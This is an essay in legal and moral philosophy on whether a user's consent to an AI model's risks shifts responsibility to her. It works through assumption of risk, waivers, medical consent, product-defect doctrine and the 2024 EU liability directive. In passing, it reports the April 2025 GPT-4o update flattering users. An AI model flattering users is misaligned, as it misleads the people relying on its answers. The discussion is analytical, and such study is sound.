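Suppose a skydiver knows that her instructor never checks the parachutes. She likes the extra thrill, jumps, and breaks both legs. On the full preference account, her consent means she can't complain that he wronged her. His other pupils would still be right to think badly of him, and the club would be right to dismiss him, because he was willing to let someone jump with a parachute he hadn't checked.

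The weakness in the fourth premise is that a complaint belongs to a particular person, whereas anyone may blame a company for releasing something recklessly. Even if Feinberg is right that consent makes the act as if it were Ana's own, her consent removes only her own complaint against the developer.

Consent may also remove responsibility without moving it to anyone else. When a boxer breaks his opponent's jaw in a fair fight, nobody has done wrong, and it would be odd to blame the injured man for his injury. Saying that consent "shifts" responsibility is misleading in such cases, because there is no wrong for him to be responsible for.

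Some duties begin only after the harm. Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason for doing something remains when a person fails to do it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. A developer has reason to protect its users from wrong doses. When it fails to protect Ana, it then has reason to find out what happened, tell her, and correct the fault before it affects another user. Ana might decline an explanation for herself, but she can't decline one for everyone else who uses the assistant.

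### Taking responsibility by declaration

One might ask whether Ana has taken on responsibility of her own, rather than whether she has lost a complaint. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have both argued that people can sometimes make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, much as they can bind themselves by promising. In Enoch's version, Williams's blameless lorry driver is not responsible at first, but he can and should take responsibility. Kiener (2025) has since developed the idea in a book on the same example.

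Kiener argues that many people were answerable from the start, in reply to the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. When one of them steps forward, she gives the victim permission to single her out, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

If Ana's box had read "I take responsibility for whatever the assistant does" and she had meant it, she might owe Ben an explanation and an apology that she could otherwise have left to someone else. But she could not take over the developer's blame, because that depends on what the developer did. Her explanation would also be incomplete, since she could tell Ben what she had asked the assistant to do but not why it did something else.

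The developer could make the same declaration more effectively, because it can investigate. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI came close to doing so when it accepted responsibility for misreading user feedback.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a much stronger version for war, in which a senior officer accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this a "blank check". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that it amounts to scapegoating whoever holds the highest office. The objection is even stronger when the person accepting responsibility is a consumer ticking a consent box, because the consumer doesn't get the rank and authority that an officer gets in return.

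### What users owe to other people

Users may also have duties simply because they use a risky machine. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider self-driving cars whose users have no duty, and perhaps no way, to intervene. They prefer to hold all users responsible together for the general risk, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on miles driven. They reject holding the user of a car that crashes personally responsible, because that person did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky.

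If a million such cars caused 200 accidents a year, at an average cost of $50,000, each user would pay $10 a year. Users would not be admitting wrongdoing by paying. Manufacturers would still be liable when they knowingly sold cars with major safety defects, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say happened with the Ford Pinto.

A similar fund for AI assistants could pay Ben. But Ana would owe her share for exposing other people to a risk, whether or not she had ticked a box. Paying it would not give the developer a defence against her own claim over the wrong dose.

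Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke place more responsibility on the individual user. They argue that only those who can respect other people's freedom, and face blame or punishment for violating it, have a right to act freely in society. A machine can't do this, so it has no such right. When Ana has the assistant act for her, she lends it her right, and the responsibility attached to that right stays with her.

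They add that this responsibility is limited. If someone helps an old man load furniture into his car and later learns that the man had stolen it, the helper is not a thief, but he contributed to the theft and has to answer for what he did.

This plausibly explains why Ana owes Ben something. It is less clear why she alone should be responsible, as they conclude. Like Ana, the developer chose to send the assistant out into society for its own ends. The argument also doesn't explain why Ana should bear a loss that the assistant caused her.

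Their view gives little support to a developer that relies on the sentence beside the box. They deny that a user becomes responsible just by knowing that something may go wrong. They also apply their conclusion only where the manufacturer has taken proper care and given the user the information she needs to decide, and a generic disclosure doesn't provide that information.

### Consent as an alibi

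In *When something goes wrong*, Berber and Srećković (2023) examine whether the law could avoid the argument about moral responsibility by borrowing informed consent from medicine. Users would hear about the risks and benefits of a machine-learning system, agree to its use in their case, and so take on part of the responsibility.

Berber and Srećković reject the proposal, warning that consent could become "an alibi for human negligence or abuse". Informed consent elsewhere doesn't cover recklessness or abuse, so someone has to be able to distinguish these from honest accidents. With machine learning this is often hard. Investigators may be unable to tell whether an error came from the model or from its training data, and the company may refuse to let outsiders inspect its software. Responsibility may also be spread over several teams, with engineers who may know little about medicine and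 doctors who may know little about the model. If nobody can tell carelessness from bad luck, a signed consent will in practice excuse both.

The danger is real, particularly if Ana has to prove that her case falls outside what she agreed to. But the burden of proof could instead fall on the developer, which could rely on her consent only after producing its test results and the records of its decision to release. Gaps in those records would count against it. Carelessness also tends to show in what people did, so an investigator can often find it without understanding the model. For example, people learned that OpenAI had no launch test for flattery without tracing any calculation inside GPT-4o. So Berber and Srećković have a strong case against letting a ticked box end the inquiry, but a weaker one against considering consent once a developer has shown that it took care.

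They also consider no-fault compensation, under which the institution that sells or uses the system pays for harm caused by the system's errors, without the injured person having to show that anyone was to blame. They see great practical advantages in this, but worry that compensation might be too small to influence a very profitable company. They find neither solution satisfactory and ask whether machine learning should make high-stakes decisions at all. Under a no-fault scheme, Ana would need to show that the assistant's error was a cause of her illness. The box she ticked would matter only if the scheme let people sign away their compensation in advance.

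## Assumption of risk in tort law

Ana could sue the developer in tort over the wrong dose. Tort is the branch of law that compensates people for injuries whether or not they have a contract with whoever caused them. The developer would probably use her agreement to plead assumption of risk, a defense it would have to prove. In the traditional version of this defense, a developer that succeeds pays Ana nothing, however careless it was.

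### The four elements

Amy Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists what a defendant must show about the injured person:

1. She knew the facts that made the situation dangerous.
2. She knew that it was dangerous.
3. She appreciated the nature and extent of the danger.
4. She exposed herself to it voluntarily.

Most American courts apply the first three subjectively, looking at what this particular person knew rather than what a sensible person in her place would have known. Stein's examples from the early years of electricity show how much this matters. In 1909 a Montana court held that a carpenter who died of an electric shock had not assumed the risk, because he was not an electrician and did not know the work was unsafe. Ten years later a North Carolina court held that a man who had worked with electric wires for over a decade had assumed the risk.

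The third element is hard to satisfy. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota held that a mechanic who knew the general risks of welding had not assumed the risk of a flame that came from drilling. The sentence beside Ana's box is much less specific than a warning that welding is dangerous.

For the fourth element, courts look for a considered choice. A worker who absentmindedly touches a meat slicer hasn't made one, and some courts doubt that employees choose freely when they could lose their job for refusing a task.

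### Three forms of the defense

Courts distinguish three forms, which have different effects on a claim.

| Form | What happened | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Express | She agreed in words to bear the risk, usually by signing a waiver | No damages, if the court enforces the agreement |
| Implied primary | The risk was part of the activity, and the defendant had no duty to remove it | No damages |
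| Implied secondary | The defendant was careless, and she knew of the resulting danger and went ahead | Formerly no damages, now usually a reduction |

The classic example of the primary form is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a case about the Flopper, a Coney Island ride in which a moving belt ran up a slope and threw people off their feet. James Murphy watched other visitors tumble, stepped on, fell and broke his kneecap. A jury found for him, but the Court of Appeals of New York reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo saw no adequate evidence that the belt was out of order. He reasoned that the risk of falling was what made the ride an adventure, that timid people could stay at home, and that those who take part in such a sport accept its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary".

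Cardozo followed that line with limits that people tend to forget. He wrote that the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure, if they had been so serious that visitors would assume someone had taken precautions, or if accidents had been so frequent that the ride was too dangerous to continue unchanged. Murphy also testified that he had landed on bare wood instead of padding. Cardozo said that, if true, this was a defect in the equipment that was neither obvious nor known, but Murphy had not built his case on it.

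*Murphy* helps an AI developer less than it first seems to. People rode the Flopper for the falls, but nobody uses an AI assistant because it occasionally gets a drug dose wrong. Such an error is also serious enough that many users would assume the developer had taken precautions against it.

In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), the Supreme Court of California gave primary assumption of risk a different basis, the limits of the defendant's duty. During a touch football game at a 1987 Super Bowl party, Kendra Knight told Michael Jewett not to play so rough. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand, and surgeons later amputated her little finger. The court upheld judgment for Jewett. Because careless collisions are part of football, players owe each other a duty only to avoid injuring someone intentionally or acting so recklessly that their conduct falls outside the ordinary game.

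Under this approach, the court looks at the nature of the activity and each side's part in it, regardless of what Knight knew or agreed to. A novice who falls over a mogul, a bump on a ski run, can't recover damages from the resort even if he has never heard of moguls. But a skier who knows the resort neglects its towropes can recover damages if one of them injures her, because bad towropes are not part of skiing.

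Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, favoring a test of whether the injured person had knowingly consented. The lead opinion replied that, under such a test, two defendants who behaved identically might fare differently because of the plaintiffs' states of mind. It also said it was "thoroughly unrealistic" to suppose that people who take up a risky activity agree to excuse other people's carelessness.

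If a court treated wrong answers as an inherent risk of using AI assistants, as moguls are of skiing, Ana would lose even if she had never seen the developer's disclosure beside the box. But courts mostly apply primary assumption of risk to sport and recreation. The Supreme Court of California extended it to bumper cars in *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), though it remarked that recreation is voluntary in a way that work and daily transport are not. Asking about a medicine seems closer to daily transport than to bumper cars.

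The other obstacle is that even the operator of a risky sport must not add to its inherent risks. The California Court of Appeal's *Branco v. Kearny Moto Park, Inc.* (1995) concerned a bicycle track with a jump called the "million dollar jump". Jumping is part of the sport, but the court held that the park had a duty not to use jumps whose design posed an extreme risk of injury. Some errors may be unavoidable in any useful assistant, but errors that an ordinary test would have caught are more like added risks.

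### Why the secondary form now usually reduces damages

For a long time lawyers had little reason to separate the primary and secondary forms, because both defeated the claim completely. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly careless also recovered nothing. As states replaced that rule with comparative fault, it became hard to explain why someone who knowingly faced a danger should still get nothing when a merely careless person got a reduced award.

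Some of California's lower courts had briefly made matters worse by holding that a person who unreasonably faced a known danger would have her damages reduced, while a person who reasonably faced one would recover nothing. Stein recounts the example of two men who run into a burning building, one to save a child and the other to save his favorite hat. Taken literally, the rule would have allowed the man saving his hat to recover some damages and the man saving the child none, even if the defendant had carelessly started the fire.

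*Knight* rejected the rule. If a defendant has breached a duty of care, the injured person's decision to go ahead doesn't cancel the breach, and a jury should divide the loss. Ana would have recovered nothing under the old rule, but now a jury could reduce her damages instead. The court said that jurors may consider a person's decision to take up an unusually risky sport even if the decision was reasonable. A developer could ask them to treat a decision to use an experimental assistant the same way.

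Stein found that over half of American jurisdictions had abandoned part of the defense, usually the secondary form, while eleven kept all its varieties. Only Massachusetts and Connecticut had abolished it completely by statute. The express and primary forms still defeat claims almost everywhere. Simons thinks this is because consenting to a risk is different from being at fault, and the idea of consent continues to shape the rules about what duties people owe.

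### Limits on waivers

Express assumption of risk can therefore protect a developer far more than secondary assumption of risk. Stein reports that at least 46 states allow waivers in some circumstances. But courts read them strictly, and some will not enforce a waiver of negligence claims unless it contains the word "negligence".

The leading case on when a waiver is void is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release from liability before a research hospital of the University of California would admit him. He later sued over the treatment he received there. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the release because the agreement affected the public interest, and listed six features that mark such agreements:

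- The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity.
- It offers the service to anyone who meets certain standards.
- Because the service is essential, the business has a decisive advantage in bargaining strength.
- It uses a standard contract and doesn't let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against its negligence.
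- The customer or her property comes under the business's control and is exposed to its carelessness.

A court can void an agreement that doesn't have all six. Hospital waivers have nearly all of them and skydiving clubs' waivers have few, which is roughly why courts void the first kind and often uphold the second.

Ana's assistant falls between the two. The developer serves almost anyone, writes the contract itself and doesn't offer to accept liability for a higher price. The assistant also controls her money, at least while it is making a payment. But she could have asked a pharmacist or paid her bills through her bank's website, so it is hard to call the service a necessity today. That could change if banks close their branches and clinics answer routine questions only through AI. A waiver that a court would enforce this year might then be void a few years later, even if its wording stayed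 the same.

Unequal bargaining power can also defeat a waiver outside *Tunkl*'s list. Courts usually refuse to enforce waivers that employers obtain from their workers, because someone who needs the job has little choice but to sign. Businesses with public duties, such as railways and utilities, can't use a contract to escape those duties.

Even a valid waiver often covers only ordinary negligence. In many states, a defendant remains liable for gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, whatever the injured person signed. A developer that overlooked an unusual drug interaction may have been ordinarily negligent. A developer that saw its assistant recommend adult doses for children in testing and released it the same week would have trouble persuading a court that a waiver excused its conduct.

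### Consent to surgery

Doctors have obtained consent to risk for much longer than software companies have, so medical consent law is a natural place to look for guidance. Its best-known American case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon operated on the back of Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, without telling him that the operation carried about a 1 percent risk of paralysis. The next day, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed and became partly paralyzed. A federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose the risks that would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to go ahead.

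Some states do not follow *Canterbury* and instead use a professional standard, under which a doctor has to disclose only what other doctors in a similar position would. Under either standard, the patient generally has to prove that disclosure would have changed the decision about treatment. Most courts ask whether a reasonable person in the patient's condition would have refused the operation if she had known of the risk.

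The law of informed consent lets patients sue for not being told about a risk. Patients who are treated carelessly have a separate claim for malpractice. The plaintiff in Canterbury v. Spence could have won his informed consent claim even if his surgeon had operated perfectly. A patient who was told about every risk in advance can still win a malpractice claim if the surgeon was drunk.

The reason, according to *Knight*, is that a patient who agrees to an operation still expects the surgeon to take care and to be liable if he doesn't. The same holds for experimental medicine. Stein cites a 2008 decision in which a federal court in Minnesota held that a patient who assumes the risk of ordinary surgical complications from an experimental technology does not assume the risk of negligence or a defective design.

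An AI developer that relies on the comparison with medical consent would have to accept this part of it too. Perfect disclosure would protect the developer from a claim that it hid the risk of wrong doses, but not from a claim that it failed to test for them.

### Choosing the experimental option

Patients who turn down standard care are an exception. Two doctors told Edith Schneider to have a biopsy of a lump in her breast, but she went to Emanuel Revici instead. According to Quimbee's summary of *Schneider v. Revici*, she signed a form that described his methods as experimental and unapproved, offered no guarantee of success and released him from all liability. He treated her with selenium and a restricted diet, and the cancer spread to her lymph system.

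Schneider sued and won, but the jury found her 50 percent responsible, as Dr. MedLaw, a columnist for *Physician's Weekly*, recounts. Revici appealed, arguing that her agreement should have defeated the claim completely. In 1987 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this defense was available and that a jury could find she had expressly assumed the risk. In *Boyle v. Revici* (1992), about another of Revici's cancer patients, the court confirmed the rule for people who knowingly gave up conventional treatment and applied it even though there was no signed consent form.

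Juries do not always go that far. In *Gray v. Gonzalez* (2002), New York's Appellate Division upheld a verdict that assigned 49 percent of the blame to a doctor who gave unconventional cancer treatment and 51 percent to the patient, who had died.

Many courts follow *Tunkl* and refuse to let doctors escape malpractice liability through a patient's agreement. Sawicki (2018) argues in *Choosing Medical Malpractice* that courts have good reason to be more receptive when a patient seeks out an unconventional treatment because it suits her own preferences. Otherwise, doctors may refuse to provide the treatment for fear of liability, and respect for her choice would mean little.

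Courts have reasoned similarly about aircraft. Stein cites *Srock v. United States* (2006), in which a federal court in Michigan held that a man who died had assumed the risk of flying in an experimental airplane. But in 1955 a federal court in New York held that airline passengers no longer generally assumed the risk of flying, because airline travel had become established.

A developer might argue that Ana, like Schneider, passed over the conventional option (a pharmacist, or the leaflet in the packet) for an experimental one. The comparison is weak on the facts. Two doctors had told Schneider what the standard course was, and her form stated that Revici's methods were unapproved. Ana signed up for a consumer product that the developer advertised to everybody. It would be awkward for the company to argue in court that its assistant is experimental while advertising it as reliable enough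 for daily use. A closed trial, with volunteers who knew that a safer released version existed, would be much closer to *Schneider*.

Familiarity can also work against users. Stein reports that state laws at first protected people from the new railroads, but that courts later expected passengers to look after their own safety and tended to favor the companies. Familiarity helped trampoline users instead. Courts initially allowed the assumption of risk defense against people injured on trampolines, but as injuries multiplied and courts recognized the danger, insurance rates rose and standards for design, maintenance and warnings became stricter. As a technology becomes more ordinary, its users know more about what can go wrong, but they can also reasonably expect more care from whoever sells it. It isn't obvious which effect will be stronger for AI assistants.

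### Voluntary but not knowing

Stein's main observation is that early AI users often act voluntarily but rarely understand the risks well enough to satisfy the knowledge elements of the defense. Defendants can easily show voluntariness because these users are often eager, though it is harder to show for employees and very hard for bystanders. If courts read the defense broadly, they could reject nearly every injured user's claim by treating the user as an adventurous early adopter, but if they read it narrowly, no AI company could ever use it.

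A user doesn't need to know how a model works to assume its risks. Most train passengers couldn't explain how the engine works, and Stein distinguishes explaining a technology from knowing its risks. People can learn the risks from experience, other users' stories or a trusted body that certifies products. The harder problem is that AI researchers often discover a gap in a system's training only after it has caused trouble. If researchers don't know the full range of risks, users can't be expected to know it either.

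Stein makes two proposals, both taken from informed consent. Under one, courts could allow the assumption of risk defense only if the company had first explained the risks more fully. This would reward companies for disclosing more, though Stein concedes that most people don't read instruction manuals. The requirement would achieve little if courts judged disclosure by its length rather than by what users understood.

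The other proposal is an objective test of knowledge for users with no special experience. Courts would ask whether a reasonable person would have known and appreciated the risk, but would still apply the subjective test to experts. Stein worries that the present rule lets users enjoy a new technology while remaining unaware of dangers that everyone else knows about. Maryland courts already apply an objective test to open and obvious risks, and California's approach in sports cases, as in *Knight*, doesn't depend on what a particular player knew.

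The first proposal makes the defense harder to use, while the second makes it easier. The second has also become more favorable to developers since Stein wrote, before the release of ChatGPT. A reasonable person in early 2022 may have known almost nothing about chatbots, but more than a billion people now use AI, and a reasonable person probably knows that chatbots sometimes make things up.

A more basic problem is that the objective test conflicts with the reason for the defense, which bars a person's claim because she agreed to a risk. She can't have agreed to a risk she didn't know about, yet the test would let a court treat Ana as having consented because she should have known. Failing to know what one should know is carelessness. Comparative fault already covers that, and it would reduce her damages without necessarily eliminating them. Stein wants to keep a separate defense for people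 who were foolhardy rather than negligent. That makes sense for someone who knew the danger and ignored it, but the subjective test would bar that person's claim too.

Chamberlain (2026) goes further in *Risks Not Assumed*, a note in the *UC Davis Law Review*, and rejects the defense for harms caused by AI. Chamberlain argues that many people aren't fully aware of the dangers of modern AI, that these harms don't fit the purposes and established limits of assumption of risk, and that applying the defense to them would make it "a harmful doctrine" again. Developers could still limit their liability in other ways, but they would have to develop AI reasonably or face the consequences.

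Chamberlain's position has some historical support. Nineteenth-century employers argued that workers assumed all the risks of a job by taking it, and legislators created workers' compensation partly in response. A rule that users assume all the risks of AI by signing up would look uncomfortably similar. Chamberlain and Stein also agree on the central fact that most users don't know what risks they are accepting.

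That fact supports rejecting the defense in most cases today, but it is a weaker reason for rejecting it in all of them, because some users do know. An engineer who has read the test report, switches off the payment limit to see what happens and loses $500 has satisfied all four elements by any standard. Stein reports that a federal appeals court held that a similarly well-informed carpet factory worker had assumed the risk when he bypassed every safety precaution and tried to repair a machine with a robotic arm himself. By contrast, a Connecticut jury awarded over $3.5 million to an electrician who had ignored warnings to move his ladder away from a robot, and found him only 2 percent negligent. The supervisor on duty had almost no training on robots. Cases like these suggest that courts can tell informed recklessness from ordinary misjudgment without a special rule for AI.

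### The elements applied to Ana

Under the generic sentence, the developer can easily prove the fourth element, because Ana chose to sign up and nobody pressed her. The developer would probably fail on the other three. Ana knew that the behavior came from training, but she didn't know that the assistant gave wrong doses, so she didn't know how often it did or how wrong they were. The mechanic who knew about welding was better informed about the flame that injured him than Ana was about the doses.

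Suppose the box had said, "In our tests, one in 5,000 answers about medicines gave a wrong dose, and some of these doses could cause serious illness." If Ana read and understood this, the developer has a good case on the first two elements and a reasonable one on the third. Someone who asks 50 such questions a year has about a 1 percent chance of receiving at least one wrong dose, assuming that the tests reflect real use and the errors are independent. Ana could weigh that risk against the trouble of checking the leaflet. But if she ticked the box without reading it, she is in the same position as before under the subjective test. The defense therefore depends heavily on whether people understand what they accept online.

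Even if the developer proves all four elements, it may not defeat her claim. If the developer was careless, its defense is secondary assumption of risk, and in most states a jury would only reduce her damages. To avoid paying any damages, the developer would need an enforceable waiver or a ruling that wrong doses are an inherent risk it had no duty to remove.

The specific sentence also wouldn't cover the fraud. Ana would learn only about ordinary mistakes even from a disclosed rate of mistaken payments, and a court that distinguishes drilling from welding would probably distinguish those mistakes from fraud too. Ben assumed no risk under either sentence.

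Specific disclosure could even hurt the developer. The sentence about doses proves that the developer knew about the errors when it released the assistant, and Ana's lawyer would ask why it hadn't fixed them. If nobody could have fixed them at a reasonable cost, the developer may not have been negligent, in which case it wouldn't need her consent as a defense to a negligence claim.

### The English defense of volenti

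English courts call the defense *volenti non fit injuria* and apply it sparingly. The claimant must have accepted both the physical danger and the loss of the right to sue if the defendant is careless. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a laborer kept drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head, although he knew that one might fall. The House of Lords held that he had not consented to the risk just by knowing about it and staying at work. The Court of Appeal did find consent in *Morris v Murray* (1990), where a man spent an afternoon drinking with a pilot and then went flying with him.

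English judges have been able to divide damages since 1945, so they have little need for a defense that defeats the whole claim. Parliament has also restricted the defense in consumer cases. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A consumer also doesn't voluntarily accept a risk merely because she agreed to such a term or knew about it. If Ana lived in Leeds and her developer had added a waiver to the sentence beside the box, the waiver would not defeat a negligence claim over the wrong dose. But the developer could limit its liability for her lost savings, because the Act allows this for financial loss if the term is fair.

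## Warnings and defective products

English law stops a business from using its terms to escape liability for injuries that its negligence causes. American product law goes further and generally stops sellers from using their terms this way even when they weren't negligent. In the United States, a skydiving club can often hold a pupil to her waiver when an instructor packed her parachute carelessly, but the company that made the parachute generally can't use a waiver against her if the fabric tore because it was defective. So it matters a good deal whether Ana's assistant is a product, like the parachute, or a service, like the lesson. American courts haven't settled this for software in general, though a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

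### Why sellers can't disclaim injuries

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard a loud noise, the steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car ran into a brick wall. Claus hadn't read the fine print on the back of the contract, which covered the replacement of defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and excluded every other obligation.

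The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to let that clause defeat the couple's claims in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus couldn't have bargained for better terms, because every member of the carmakers' trade association used the same warranty, and three of them made over 90 percent of American passenger cars. An ordinary buyer also wouldn't have understood that a promise about spare parts took away his claim for a broken arm. Helen, who had signed nothing, could rely on the law's implied promise that the car was fit to drive.

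Other courts soon based the seller's duty on tort law, so it no longer depended on a contract. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes such developments in works called Restatements, which don't bind courts but often persuade them. Under section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), disclaimers and waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim against the seller of a new product for harm to a person. The Institute reasoned that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to agree to fair limits. It left open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power, for instance through a strong consumer group, could trade some of their rights for a benefit.

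A drawback of Section 18 is that it would ignore some users' choice of a lower price over the right to hold the developer liable. Suppose a developer offered an assistant at $20 a month with full liability and at $12 without. Some adults would sincerely prefer the cheaper one, and their choice would count morally under Simons's full preference test.

The usual defense of the rule is that the seller can judge and spread the loss better than the user can. If one user in 10,000 suffers a $50,000 illness each year, the developer can cover this by charging every user $5 a year. At that rate, a user who gives up her claim to save $96 a year has made a good bargain, but she would lose by it if the rate were 50 times higher, and she can't learn the rate from a generic disclosure. This defense is weaker where the developer has disclosed measured failure rates and users understand them, though a user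 who made a good bet could still face a $50,000 bill that she can't pay.

### Three kinds of defect

A seller is strictly liable for injuries only if the product was defective. Section 2 of the Third Restatement recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The bottle that bursts because of a hidden flaw is an example.
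- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

The sentence beside Ana's box is a poor warning, because "may be unpredictable" doesn't tell her to check a dose against the leaflet. The developer could reply that it has no duty to warn people that chatbots make mistakes, because everybody knows that. That reply is more convincing for a wrong film recommendation than for a wrong dose that looks plausible and has the right units.

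Even if the developer improves the warning, it doesn't replace a reasonably safe design, according to comment l to section 2. If the maker can reasonably design a risk out of the product, it must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk in place and warn about it.

The Institute had taken a different view in 1965, when its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* let sellers assume that people read and heed warnings, so a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. But people skip warnings, forget them and get distracted. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tire warned that this could kill him. The tire exploded. The Supreme Court of Texas followed comment l and upheld the finding of a design defect, partly because competitors already made tires with a safer bead, the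 edge that grips the wheel.

If Ana's assistant could have checked each dose against a drug database for a fraction of a cent, a prominent warning about doses wouldn't excuse the developer for leaving out the check. Ana's failure to heed the warning could still reduce her damages in most states.

### Unavoidably unsafe products

Comment k to section 402A of the Second Restatement makes an exception that looks promising for AI developers. It covers products that nobody can make safe with present knowledge. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had very serious side effects but was worth using because untreated rabies kills. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives proper warnings. The comment applies the same rule to some new and experimental drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee.

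A developer might argue that a learned system belongs in this group because nobody can train a large model that never errs, the benefits are considerable, and the developer told users about the remaining risk. This argument seems reasonable for a system that helps doctors choose among last-resort cancer treatments.

This argument is weaker for Ana's assistant. The vaccine's maker couldn't remove the side effects without losing the protection, but Ana's developer could block answers about doses, or add a database check, and still sell an assistant that books trains. Only the risk left after such measures counts, and it may be small. Patients also usually receive a vaccine from a doctor who knows its risks, while Ana had only the sentence beside the box. Courts have mostly limited comment k to drugs, vaccines and other medical products, and many require the maker to show that the particular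 product qualifies for the exception.

A developer that did qualify for the exception would still need to give proper warnings, which for a drug means naming the known side effects. It would also remain liable for negligence and manufacturing defects. So the exception offers little protection to a developer that relies on a generic disclosure.

### When a model departs from its specification

Suppose the developer's published specification states that the assistant gives only doses from the official drug label, but the assistant gives Ana three times that dose. This could be a manufacturing defect, where the developer carried out a good design badly, or a design defect, where it carried out a bad design as planned. If it is a manufacturing defect, the developer is liable however well it tested the model. If it is a design defect, Ana usually has to show that a safer design was reasonable,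 and the developer can reply that nobody knew how to build one.

An AI product that behaves differently from what its developer specified arguably has a manufacturing defect. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California described a product with a manufacturing defect as one that differs from the "manufacturer's intended result" or from other units of the same line. A model specification is a fairly good record of the intended result, and developers present it as one, so they would have little basis for objecting if a court treated it that way.

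A manufacturing defect can affect every unit, although a fault that widespread normally points to the design. If a factory makes 10,000 ladders from a soft alloy when the drawings call for a hard one, all 10,000 have a manufacturing defect. Training could be similar, as a single production run that yields one faulty file. Ana's copy of the model could therefore have a manufacturing defect even though its parameters are the same as every other copy's, unlike a burst bottle, which differs from the thousands that held.

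Copies with the same parameters can also give different answers, since most chatbots choose their words partly at random. The unit is still the chatbot rather than each answer, so one wrong dose in 5,000 answers is different from one bad bottle in 5,000. It is more like a coffee machine that sprays boiling water once in 5,000 cups, which is a single machine with a fault that shows up once in 5,000 uses.

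A better argument for calling it a design defect is that nobody can build a model from its specification, which describes how the developer hopes the model will behave. OpenAI, as noted earlier, calls its own Model Spec partly a target. A ladder drawing, by contrast, describes how to make a good ladder, and a worker can measure a rail against it and reject the rail. The developer also tests the finished model before release. A ladder company that ships soft rails doesn't know it is doing so, but a developer that measures one wrong dose in 5,000 and releases the model anyway has decided to sell a product with that error rate.

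Treating every departure from a published specification as a manufacturing defect would also have odd results. Most specifications call for accurate answers, so the developer would be liable for any harmful mistake, even one that no developer could have avoided. A company that published no specification would escape this liability, since nobody could show a departure.

Design defect is therefore probably the better label for most learned behavior. The manufacturing label fits cases in which the developer's own procedure went wrong, as when it uploads the wrong version of a model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes such a case, in which a coding mistake reversed the reward and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had scored lowest. If OpenAI had sold that model, the model would have had a manufacturing defect by almost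 any definition, even though every copy would have had the same parameters.

The choice of label often won't affect the result. When the April 2025 update to GPT-4o began flattering users, the previous version was a safer alternative. A user injured by the flattery could have cited that version as a reasonable alternative design. The label matters most for errors that no available method would have prevented, where a design claim may well fail.

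Ana may not need to choose a label either. Section 3 of the Third Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only with a defective product and other causes don't explain it. Something similar happened in *Henningsen*, where the crash had damaged the front of the car too badly for anyone to tell what had failed. A published specification could also help Ana, since a court might treat its statements as promises about the product.

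### The European directive

The European Union uses a single test of defectiveness. Its new rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replace a 1985 directive and cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction changed the date from December 9 in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

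The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by December 9. In August, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a law on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. On December 4, Januschewsky found that Austria had only a ministry's draft. If Ana lived in Vienna and Austria missed the deadline, she would at first have to rely on an Austrian act of 1988, though judges would have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as they could.

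The new rules expressly treat software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. They cover a free assistant if the developer supplies it as part of its business, but not open-source software developed and shared outside any business. An assistant already on sale before the deadline can come under the new rules later if it is substantially modified, including by an update or its own continued learning, because it then counts as a new product.

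### What people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Courts apply this test objectively, asking what the public at large is entitled to expect, so the assistant would be no less defective if Ana were a software engineer who knew all about chatbots. Under assumption of risk, by contrast, her own knowledge is usually decisive.

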